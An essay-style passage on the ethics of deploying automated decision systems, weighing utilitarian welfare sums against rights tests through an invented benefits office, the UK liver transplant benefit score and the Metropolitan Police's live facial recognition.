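In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for ranking options by total welfare. Suppose someone must choose among the office's four options without knowing which of the 100,000 claimants they will be, with an equal chance of being each. A rational person facing this gamble picks the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility here is the average welfare of all claimants, which is 61 under full automation and 60.1 under human review. Because the number of claimants is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest total.

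Harsanyi also proved a theorem that does not rely on the thought experiment. It assumes that each person's preferences about risky prospects, and society's, satisfy the standard conditions of rational choice, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Giving everyone equal weight requires a further argument about comparing different people's utilities.

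Rawls used a similar veil of ignorance but rejected adding up welfare. Liang and Lu put both views into one formula, in which a person behind the veil uses a curve to transform the utility of each possible identity, then adds up the results. The formula gives Harsanyi's answer when the curve is a straight line. Bending the curve represents caution about who one might turn out to be, and extreme caution gives Rawls's concern with the worst off. Rawls himself, however, argued that people behind the veil should not treat the choice as a gamble, because they have no probabilities to work with and are choosing for life.

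Cooper and colleagues tested whether people treat inequality in society and personal risk alike. They told participants that the policy they chose would affect them too, in a way they could not predict. If concern about inequality were just caution about one's own prospects, participants should have been as cautious here as in gambles about their own lives. Instead, 73% were more averse to inequality in society than to personal risk. This suggests that most people care about something Harsanyi's argument leaves out, though it doesn't refute him, because he was describing how an impartial person ought to choose. Philosophers also dispute whether the utility in his theorem, a number derived from a person's choices among gambles, measures how well that person's life goes.

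### The separateness of persons

Rawls thought utilitarians took a principle that is sensible for one person and applied it to society as if society were one person. Nozick similarly argued that no larger social being enjoys the gain. A claimant who falls from 40 to 34 receives nothing from the 90,000 people who rise to 64.

Utilitarians reply that they need no such being, because every option leaves somebody worse off than they might have been. If the office chooses human review, 90,000 separate people each go without two points they could have had, and they are as real as the 10,000. The objection also can't rule out all trade-offs between people, because governments could then hardly tax anyone to build a road.

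The critics can accept this and still object to adding up welfare across people. They can compare people one at a time instead. Compared with human review, full automation costs each member of the small group nine points and gains each member of the large group two. Human review is therefore better on this comparison, however large the large group is. This seems to me the better version of the objection, although the critics still need to explain when many small benefits may outweigh a grave harm.

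Priority weighting does not avoid the problem, because it still adds up welfare across people. With α at 2, human review scores higher than full automation in the office as it stands. If the large group grew beyond about 122,000, full automation would again score higher.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Adding up scores also requires a point to mean the same for everyone. Two people who both score their lives at 6 may not be equally well off, and no instrument can measure whether they are. Layard and Oparina concede that such comparisons are imperfect, but argue that life satisfaction scores must be broadly comparable, because otherwise they would not track people's circumstances and behaviour as they do. Cooper and colleagues are warier of averaging raw scores. In their survey, each participant rated the lives of five imaginary people, which showed how that participant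 used the scale.

Rough comparisons of welfare are hard to avoid. An official who gives an eviction priority over a delayed refund has made one. The office can test its decision by asking how wrong the comparison would have to be to change it. In the benefits office, full automation ranks below human review if a point in the small group represents more than twice as much welfare as a point in the large one. It ranks below caseworkers only if the ratio is more than six. A twofold error seems plausible when the office is comparing people in very different circumstances, so I trust automation's advantage over caseworkers much more than its advantage over human review.

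### What the sum leaves out

Some effects on welfare never get into the figures. Claimants who get a refusal from a machine, with nobody to ask about it, may stop trusting the office and delay claiming until they are in serious trouble. Neighbours who hear about it may do the same. Utilitarianism counts these effects, so their omission is not a fault in the theory, but the office still has to decide using figures that leave them out.

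The *Green Book* offers a partial remedy, the switching value, which is how far an assumption would have to change before another option ranked higher. Full automation leads human review by 90,000 points, or 0.9 points per claimant, so an unmeasured loss of trust slightly larger than that would reverse the result. If the loss spread to a million residents, just over 0.09 points each would be enough. The lead also disappears if the large group ends up at 63 instead of 64. Officials must also adjust for optimism bias, because appraisals tend to overstate benefits and understate costs. For the same reasons, the UK government does not decide by the ranking alone. Officials must also consider effects they cannot price, the risks, and who gains and who loses.

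### Must the office deploy?

Utilitarianism requires an organisation to choose the option with the largest total welfare, so it should reject a system that does more good than harm if another option does better. If the best option is an automated one, the office must deploy it. Keeping the caseworkers because the staff prefer things as they are would forgo 300,000 points, which on this view is as wrong as causing a loss of that size.

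This demand would be oppressive as a rule for private life. It is less so for a public office, which exists to serve other people and has no private life. The demand also allows for caution, because waiting and running a trial are among the options. When the effects are uncertain or hard to reverse, the assessor should count the value of being able to change course. Another objection remains, which is that the office may owe its claimants a hearing regardless of the effect on total welfare.

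Rule utilitarians try to accommodate that thought. They choose the general rules whose acceptance would produce the most welfare, and judge each decision by them. Suppose ten offices each calculate that dropping human review would gain 90,000 points. Eight are right, but the other two have an unnoticed software fault, and each loses 500,000 points without reviewers to catch it. Dropping review in all ten offices therefore gains 720,000 points and loses 1,000,000. A rule requiring review produces more welfare than letting each office follow its own calculation.

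Critics ask why an office that knew it was one of the eight should obey the rule. If it need not, the rule has an exception for every case where breaking it does more good, and rule utilitarianism becomes equivalent to act utilitarianism. The best reply is that the offices cannot tell which of them are the eight, and all ten would claim the exception. This is persuasive while the software is unreliable, but if only one office in fifty had such a fault, the same arithmetic would favour dropping the rule, and claimants would no longer get a hearing.

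## A score that maximises benefit: liver transplants in the United Kingdom

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used an estimate of benefit to help decide who gets a liver transplant. Livers are scarce, and NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that manages organ donation, counted 781 people on the waiting list in its 2024–25 report. In September 2026, deceased donation was running 9% below the previous year, according to Hits Radio's *Health officials make plea after 'sharp' decline in organ donation*. Under the old system, the local transplant centre was offered a liver first and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. The National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) replaced this with a national ranking of adult patients, recalculated for every liver.

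The Transplant Benefit Score used for the ranking comes from a prediction model, a set of regression equations that statisticians fitted to past patients' records. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the model AI in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* because it comes from a data-driven optimisation process and is too complex for doctors or patients to follow in their heads. One reader replied that calling this kind of regression AI is "itself a kind of snake oil", but the ethical questions are the same whichever label is used.

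### How the score works

For each patient and each available liver, the model predicts two survival curves, one with the transplant and one without. It uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age, type of disease and blood test results, and seven about the donor. A curve gives the probability that the patient will still be alive on each day of the next five years, and the area under it is the number of days the patient can expect to live within that period. The score is the difference between the two areas:

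Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

A patient who can expect to live 1,600 days with the liver and 900 without it scores 700. The maximum score is 1,826, the number of days in five years.

The score covers only livers from donors who died after a brain injury, and even those go first to children and to people whose livers have suddenly failed. When a donor dies because their heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. A random draw sends about one liver in ten to a separate list for people with rarer conditions, who are ranked by waiting time. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, patients selected by the score received 2,389 of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first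 seven and a half years, or a little over a third.

### Why NHSBT chose benefit

The NHS considered three goals, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. Ranking by *need* puts the patient likely to die soonest first. This is easy to understand and prevents deaths on the waiting list, but the sickest patients may not live as long after the operation. Ranking by *utility* puts the patient likely to live longest after a transplant first, which gets the most use out of each liver but leaves the sickest to die. Ranking by *benefit* puts the patient who gains the most extra life first. A utilitarian would prefer ranking by benefit to ranking by "utility", despite the latter's name, because a transplant doesn't add the years a patient would have lived without it.

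The working group that made the choice had a specific brief. As NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records, it was to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joined the list. Statisticians simulated each rule on the 1,287 patients who registered in 2013 and the 629 livers that became available. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the results:

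| Rule | Died, or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Allocating livers by benefit came first or joint first on both measures, and NHSBT expected it to save 45 more lives a year than existing practice. But allocating by need prevented just as many deaths and achieved 606 of the 681 extra patient-years. The new score's distinctive feature, subtracting one curve from the other, added only 75 patient-years, or 1.4%.

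The totals come to about four years per patient, which suggests that the simulation also stopped at around five years. If so, it could not have shown what happens to people who could gain decades of life.

### What the five-year limit removes

Take two invented patients, aged 65 and 30, and suppose for simplicity that their doctors know exactly how long each will live.

| | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
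|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 1 | 3 |
| Years left with a transplant | 15 | 40 |
| Lifetime gain | 14 | 37 |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

The limit reduces the younger patient's gain from 37 years to 2 and the older patient's from 14 to 4. The older patient then ranks first, despite having less than half the younger patient's lifetime gain. If the younger patient could survive five years without a transplant, their score would be zero, however soon they died after that.

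In 2024, researchers measured the effect with records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. They took 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whose records were complete and who were ill enough to join the UK list, and modelled the score that each would receive. The two age groups they compared were equally ill on UKELD, the standard British measure of severity. These are the medians:

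| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Three quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, and three quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while still too well to qualify for the list, whereas many younger ones had to become severely ill before they could score that high. The equivalent American and Eurotransplant programmes did not prioritise patients by age.

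Almost the entire gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same for both groups, because most recipients in either group live for at least five years and the model doesn't count survival beyond that. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the part of the score meant to capture how long a liver will be useful therefore has very little effect, and the score mostly measures need.

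A rough calculation shows how much the limit matters. The medians differ by 611 days, or about 20 months. The younger patient gains more overall if, after the fifth year, a transplant adds at least 20 months more to their life than to the older patient's. This is very likely, because their ages differ by several decades.

The score made an existing gap in waiting times between younger and older patients much wider. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that patients aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than the over-60s before the scheme, and that the gap between younger patients and the over-60s had since grown to 156 days.

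### Deaths on the waiting list

The scheme's developers judged it by the aims they had set. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplants did not worsen.

The later record is more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, according to the ninety-month review, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, so at least one year was worse than any in the comparison period. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The range doesn't isolate the score's effect, because the pandemic disrupted some of those years and NHSBT revised the equations in 2022.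 The early improvement doesn't isolate it either, because NHSBT introduced national sharing at the same time as the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the gain came from very ill patients receiving livers in regions that previously had too few.

The model also had an unintended fault. It predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, so for about three years it rarely selected cancer patients. The model used a separate set of equations for each group, based on different past patients, which made the anomaly hard to spot by reading either set. The 2022 revision was meant to correct this, but it left the five-year limit in place. A patient group had warned about that limit in 2015, three years before launch.

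### The 2025 review

NHSBT eventually commissioned a review of the whole scheme, which produced draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to them on behalf of people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. The draft proposed a simpler score based on need that included quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. Age would no longer be an "unadjusted variable" in the calculation. Patients could appeal against their priority, and there would be a tool to calculate scores.

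The review committee had finished by the end of the year. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025), NHSBT's medical director for transplantation, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025) reports that NHSBT's statisticians were already examining the effects the recommendations would have. In July 2026, though, NHSBT's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the old score. Patients have some reason to worry about delay, since PSC Support complains that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. PSC Support also wants doctors to keep choosing who receives livers from circulatory-death donors until the new system has proved fair, because that discretion has helped some patients whom the score disadvantages.

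In December 2026 NHSBT announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Doctors and families had protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults.

### A fault in the aim or in the measure?

A utilitarian can reasonably reject the five-year limit, because the aim was to get the most life out of each liver and the score leaves out most of that life. The developers chose five years because they lacked longer follow-up data. Narayanan and colleagues call this a target-construct mismatch, the same problem as in the American health programme that predicted spending instead of illness. Seven patient groups make a largely utilitarian complaint about age in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They say the limit underestimates the benefit to younger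 people and that NHSBT now has enough data to look further ahead.

But removing the limit would create a different error. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant, although a patient who misses one liver may be offered another. Of the two invented patients, the 30-year-old can wait three years and the 65-year-old only one. If a second suitable liver is sure to arrive in the second year, both survive only if the older patient gets the first. A utilitarian would therefore sometimes choose the older patient despite the smaller lifetime gain. This doesn't justify the present score, which ignores the chance of a later offer. If older patients with higher scores keep joining the list, the younger one may never reach the front.

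Narayanan and colleagues also find fault with the score's aim. In an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, they argued that using predictions to make decisions about people has recurring flaws and that institutions should often reject it. Their example is detaining defendants before trial for what they might do, based on predictions barely more accurate than a coin flip. They are more sympathetic to the liver score, because somebody has to ration livers quickly among thousands of potential recipients and health outcomes are easier to predict than crime. But they worry that automation favours whatever is easy to calculate. Many people think that a patient born with liver disease has a stronger claim to a liver than one who drank heavily, but no committee wants to decide how many points a drinker should lose. Adding up years of life avoids that argument, so an organisation can adopt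 a utilitarian policy without debating it. Narayanan and colleagues would accept such a policy if it resulted from a democratic process.

This has some merit, but the old system was also a formula, as the reader who objected to the word "AI" pointed out, and every rule for rationing livers puts somebody last. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change in favour of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". Without the limit, the disadvantaged would often be older patients and others whose conditions shorten their lives even after a transplant. Someone who thinks that a 65-year-old has as strong a claim to be saved as a 30-year-old would object to a lifetime score even if better data made it perfectly accurate.

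The evidence suggests that the age gap came mainly from how the score measured benefit. The score ranked younger patients behind people who probably had less life to gain, which is not a utilitarian aim. The case is therefore a poor test of what happens when a health service does maximise years of life. In defending the score, NHSBT hardly mentioned that goal. Its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that the task was to prevent deaths on the waiting list and "transplant those who are most in need".

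### What critics from the other approaches would change

Someone who judges the scheme by capabilities would object that it counts only days alive. One patient quoted by the patient groups, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, could do nothing but nap on the sofa by the second year. The score subtracts each of those days in full, as if it were as good as a day after a transplant. The review's proposal to include quality of life would help, although PSC Support agrees with the committee that there are no validated tools for measuring it in this setting. The effect would also depend on whether the score adjusts for quality of life before or after the transplant. Counting a miserable wait in a patient's favour would give priority to people who can do very little now, while counting a poor expected quality of life after the operation against a patient would push disabled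 people down the list.

For a Rawlsian, the allocation depends on who is worst off, which could plausibly mean the patients who will die soonest without a transplant or those who have lived the fewest years. On the first interpretation, livers should go by need, and NHSBT's simulation suggests that this would lose only 75 of 5,262 patient-years. On the second, younger patients have the stronger claim, even when they could survive longer without a transplant than older patients.

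The simulation defined need as the shortest predicted survival without a transplant. By that measure, the older Scottish patients would still come first, with a predicted survival of 263 days against 861 for the younger patients. If need is measured by UKELD instead, the two groups tie. Allocating livers by need would therefore not close the age gap by itself, which is why the recommendation about age is important.

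A rights-based critic can accept that nobody is entitled to a particular liver and that some people will have to wait, but may find it harder to accept how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who joined the list in 2021, was treated. According to Narayanan and colleagues, who draw on a *Financial Times* investigation, she found out by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and there was no appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She worked out how age affected the score from a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built.

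This critic would want patients to have an explanation and an appeal even if the score were perfectly accurate. Appeals are awkward when livers are scarce, because each successful one moves another patient down the list without giving that patient a chance to respond. A panel could limit the unfairness by considering only wrong data and conditions that the equations handle badly, so that articulate patients gain no advantage. PSC Support adds that appeals can't work unless patients can see and understand their scores.

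## Testing a deployment against individual rights

Part of Sarah Meredith's complaint about the liver score was that nobody would explain it to her, and saving more years of life for other patients would not have answered that. A rights test addresses complaints of this kind. It sorts the options into those a deployer may choose and those it may not, whereas a welfare count ranks them. Other considerations then decide among the permitted options. How much the test rules out depends on which rights the assessor recognises and whether those rights allow exceptions.

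### Side constraints and legal rights

Nozick's side constraints are moral limits that hold whether or not any law contains them. They limit each person's own conduct, even when breaking them would prevent worse violations by others. Someone who wanted only to minimize rights violations might frame an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several people. Nozick called that outlook a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it, because framing the man would violate his rights. By the same reasoning, police who wrongfully detain someone cannot excuse it by pointing to the assaults their methods prevent. Nozick left open whether a constraint may be broken to avert a catastrophe.

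Legal human rights come from treaties, constitutions and statutes, and they mainly bind public authorities. The European Convention on Human Rights, which covers 46 countries including the UK, contains rights of different strengths. The ban on torture is absolute, so no emergency or benefit can justify breaking it. The rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly are qualified, which means a public authority may interfere with them if the law allows it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, such as public safety or preventing crime. The right to a fair hearing is in between, because courts accept limits on it, such as deadlines for appeals, but not limits that destroy its essence.

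An absolute right works much like a side constraint. A qualified right is weaker, since it only obliges the authority to justify what it does. Nozick's theory and human rights law also differ on what people have rights to. Nozick thought that taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour, so he would have objected to the existence of a tax-funded benefits office, whereas human rights law gives people who claim benefits the right to a hearing.

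### The proportionality test

Before a court considers whether an interference with a qualified right is proportionate, it checks that the interference is lawful. The rules behind it must be public, and clear enough to stop officials from acting on a whim. If they are, the court applies the proportionality test, which in the UK has four stages:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Is the purpose important enough to justify limiting a right?
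2. **Rational connection.** Does the measure help to achieve that purpose?
3. **Necessity.** Could the authority use a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the purpose?
4. **Fair balance.** Do the benefits outweigh the effects on people's rights?

A measure must pass every stage. Suppose a school wants to take pupils' fingerprints to speed up the lunch queue. Shorter queues are a reasonable aim and fingerprints would help, but plastic cards would work almost as well. The plan therefore fails at the necessity stage, and nobody has to weigh the time saved against the intrusion of taking fingerprints.

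At the necessity stage, a less intrusive alternative counts against a deployment only if it would achieve the aim well enough. The school could always leave the queue as it is, but that would abandon the aim. Hard cases are usually about how effective the alternative must be.

### The verdict on the benefits office

Suppose the invented benefits office is in a country bound by the Convention. Full automation would violate the right to a fair hearing, which the European Court of Human Rights applies to most disputes about welfare benefits. An office may make its initial decision however it likes if claimants can then challenge it before an independent tribunal, but full automation gives them no way to do so. This destroys the right altogether, and full automation's lead in total welfare cannot make up for that. Full automation would also fail at the necessity stage, because adding human review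 would restore a hearing and still improve on the caseworkers.

Automation with human review solves that problem but still reads everyone's bank and health records, which interferes with private life. Paying the right people the right amount is a legitimate aim, and the records help, but it is doubtful that they are necessary. The form-only system does without them and leaves each group only one point worse off, but it achieves only 110,000 of the 210,000 points that the office would gain by replacing caseworkers with the record-reading system. The form-only system is therefore enough if the aim is to decide claims better than caseworkers do, but not if the aim is to decide them as well as possible.

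An office could exploit this by describing its aim so narrowly that only its preferred system would do. For example, "to check every claim against bank data" describes a method. A reviewer should insist on an aim stated as a result for claimants or taxpayers, then look for less intrusive designs. The office could ask a bank only whether someone's income is below the limit, or check records only when a form leaves a doubt. It should also ask claimants for their views, since they may not think their privacy should be traded for accuracy at all. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients objected to the city's fraud model on grounds of rights.

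| | Full automation | Automation with human review | Form-only system with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legitimate aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helps to achieve it | Yes, on average | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Fair balance | No | Depends on who sees the records and for how long | Yes |

The form-only system passes because it leaves those records alone. Keeping the caseworkers is also permissible. Decision-makers can then compare welfare to choose between the two, and this comparison favours the form-only system.

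Nothing discussed so far helps the 1,500 people who cannot claim without help. On Nozick's view, the office wrongs nobody by closing its counter. But if many of these people are disabled, equality law may require the office to offer another way to apply.

### Bans and assessments in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses both outright bans and case-by-case assessments. Article 5, which lists the banned practices, has applied since 2 February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One ban stops employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer cannot justify such a system by showing that it makes staff more productive. Another ban covers building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The 2026 amendments added a ban on systems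 that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Several of these bans involve some weighing. Scoring people on their social behaviour is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, it must be strictly necessary, national law must permit it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand.

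Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, though not for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so all three of the invented office's systems would probably qualify. The assessment must describe:

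- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the results of the assessment to the national regulator and update them when circumstances change. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. Article 27 therefore binds nobody yet, although Article 5 separately requires such an assessment before police can rely on its exceptions.

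Article 27 requires less than a proportionality test. A deployer must describe the risks, but need not compare its system with a less intrusive one or show that the benefits justify the interference. The benefits office could complete the whole assessment honestly and still link everybody's health records. EU data protection law partly makes up for this, because its impact assessments for risky uses of personal data must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

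### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, began trials of live facial recognition in 2016 and has used it regularly since January 2020. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the judgment in a legal challenge to its use, describes how it works. Officers set up cameras, usually movable ones, and put up signs. Software turns the face of everyone who walks through a small area into a set of numbers, compares these with the faces on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If the score is below a threshold, the software immediately deletes the numbers and blurs the face on the officers' screen. If it is above the threshold, officers receive an alert, look at the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. The threshold has been 0.64 since July 2024,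 up from 0.6.

The Met's watchlists contained an average of 15,537 names across the 130 deployments it carried out between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025, in which it scanned 1,707,194 people.

Under the Met's current policy, officers may use the cameras at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important infrastructure, or where they have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be present. To find crime hotspots, analysts divide London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police area. An authorising officer must then apply a version of the proportionality test, and must refuse permission if less intrusive methods could achieve the same objective.

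On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, and police stopped Thompson. He is a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. His brother was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group supporting him, says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers checked him for scars and tattoos, even though he had shown them several identity documents. The Met later paid him a settlement.

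The software confused two brothers, which is hardly surprising. The more serious failure was how officers treated a man they already suspected was the wrong one. The current policy says that an alert alone should not be treated as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. A deployer that buys such a system is also choosing how its staff will respond to alerts, and a rights test has to cover both the software and that response.

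A police force in the EU could not lawfully run London's hotspot deployments in their present form. Their watchlists can include people suspected of theft or damage to property, which are not among the serious crimes for which Article 5 makes an exception, and the officer who authorises the deployments works for the same force.

### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court in May 2024. The Met reviewed its policy and published a new one that September. The claimants then settled the part of their case about the old policy and challenged the new one, so the judges never ruled on whether the police had treated Thompson lawfully.

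The case concerned legality, which is considered before proportionality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's new policy still gave officers too much freedom over location. Their expert, Martin Utley, estimated that 85% of London lay in or near a crime hotspot, or 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The Met estimated that the hotspots where it could actually place cameras covered 7.6% of the city.

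On 21 April 2026, Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They held that the percentages were irrelevant because the size of the area a rule covers does not determine whether the rule is clear or arbitrary. The policy limited why officers could use the cameras, whom they could look for and where, and required them to consider proportionality every time. The judges considered this enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

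The claimants accepted that the police may use the technology in some circumstances, and they did not argue that the Met's use of it was disproportionate. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that they did not challenge its use at major public events as such. The judges said they had heard no developed argument about discrimination. They agreed that the Met may have used the same watchlist in different places, but this concerned how officers applied the policy, not its terms. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, because that would have been speculation. William Page of Birmingham Law School argues on the legal blog Inforrm that the policy's legality therefore rests on an incomplete analysis.

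A longer watchlist gives each innocent passer-by more faces to be mistaken for. The judgment cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory in which the system, at the old threshold, wrongly matched about one person in 60,000 when the watchlist had 1,000 names, and one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. These results call into question the judges' view that, if a watchlist already contains some people whom the police may look for, adding others makes no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by, since the cameras scan them anyway.

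According to Inforrm, by May 2026 Thompson had said he intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch was raising money to pay for it. He would first need a court's permission. Big Brother Watch says the government plans to put a new legal framework for facial recognition before Parliament while expanding its use fivefold.

### What the scans and arrests count for

The Met tested fixed live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London, for six months. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by. One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, was jailed for two years. The Met planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

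British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, had a very different result when they scanned more than half a million faces in 18 deployments at London stations between February and July 2026. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that the system produced one alert, which was wrong, and that the police arrested nobody. The trial cost £320,786. The police have since extended it for four months and taken it into Underground stations.

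A utilitarian assessor would instead estimate the harm that the Croydon arrests prevented and subtract the scheme's disadvantages, including any unease among passers-by. Suppose that each person scanned loses a hundredth of a point on the benefits office's scale of 0 to 100. The total loss is then 4,700 points, and the scheme breaks even if the arrests are worth an average of about 27 points each. That seems plausible for the arrest of someone who would otherwise have committed a rape, but less so for that of a minor offender. The assessor must also ask how many of the 173 the police would have caught anyway, and what else the officers could have done with their time.

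The railway trial looks like a waste of money by comparison, unless the cameras deterred people. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, told reporters that a shop succeeds if it deters people, but police who set out to catch people succeed only if they catch them. A utilitarian might still extend the trial to learn more, but would want a reason to expect better results underground.

Someone who believes that scanning an innocent person's face violates a side constraint would judge the two trials equally wrong, even though Croydon led to 173 arrests and the railway trial led to none. Big Brother Watch comes close to this position when it says that the technology "treats millions of innocent people like suspects". But many people who believe in side constraints would deny that the scan violates one. A police officer may look at passers-by and compare them with a picture of a wanted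 man. Nozick's rights protect people's bodies and property, and the cameras touch neither. Critics can answer that no officer could remember 15,000 faces, and that being on a street is different when the state can identify anyone it is looking for, especially for protesters. Carlo stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the Met had announced that it would use the cameras.

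The false flags look different too. The Met's system gave 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and in four of those cases officers did not approach the person at all. That is a tiny number beside the people scanned, and a utilitarian will probably conclude that it hardly affects the total. A defender of side constraints will look at how the police treated each of the other eight. A polite question that ends as soon as the person shows some identification may wrong nobody. Threatening to arrest an innocent man for refusing to give fingerprints is much harder to defend, and it gets no easier if the error rate is low. (Whether people also have a right against being exposed to such a risk is a separate question.)

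Under the proportionality test, courts consider a deployment's effects but do not necessarily add them up across people. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that the cameras had a negligible effect on a passer-by who was neither on the watchlist nor stopped, and that this effect did not carry more weight because many other people were affected in the same way. Holgate and Farbey summarise this as "a matter of judgment not multiplication". Refusing to add up small effects usually protects individuals from being outweighed by a crowd, but here it helped the police because the small effects were those on the many passers-by.

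Under the Met's policy, by contrast, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. An authorising officer who followed it would have to treat half a million scans as serious, and would struggle to justify repeating the railway trial at the same stations without new evidence that it would work.

### When rights conflict

People have rights to both safety and privacy, and a test that requires respecting everyone's rights seems to give no answer when the two conflict. According to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*, the Met's annual report recorded 962 arrests using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them for offences against women and girls, including rape and strangulation. Transport for London defends the railway scheme partly by arguing that fear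 of sexual harassment affects how women travel. A woman who avoids the last train home out of fear has lost some freedom of movement, as Carlo did when she avoided the demonstration.

Nozick replies that rights cannot conflict if they only forbid actions, because a police force can respect all of them at once by refraining from the forbidden acts. The attacker violates the woman's rights, but the police do not violate them by failing to scan the attacker's face. The drawback is that nobody then has a right to police protection they have not paid for or been promised.

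Human rights law requires states to take reasonable steps to protect people from serious violence, so rights can conflict. The law resolves some of these conflicts by ranking one right above another. Police may not torture a suspect to find a victim, for example, however urgent the search. Measures that limit qualified rights must be a proportionate way to protect people, and applying this test often makes the conflict smaller than it first appeared. Near a station where attacks have happened, a watchlist of men wanted for rape protects women travelling late at night nearly as well as one that also includes people wanted for theft, and it puts fewer innocent people at risk of a false match.

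### Whether proportionality lets the weighing back in

Nozick would have objected to the final stage of the proportionality test, where a judge asks whether the benefits outweigh the interference, because it treats a right as one more consideration to weigh, though perhaps a heavy one, and so gives up what makes rights distinctive. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly objected to constitutional courts balancing rights against public goals, fearing that rights would lose their priority over those goals.

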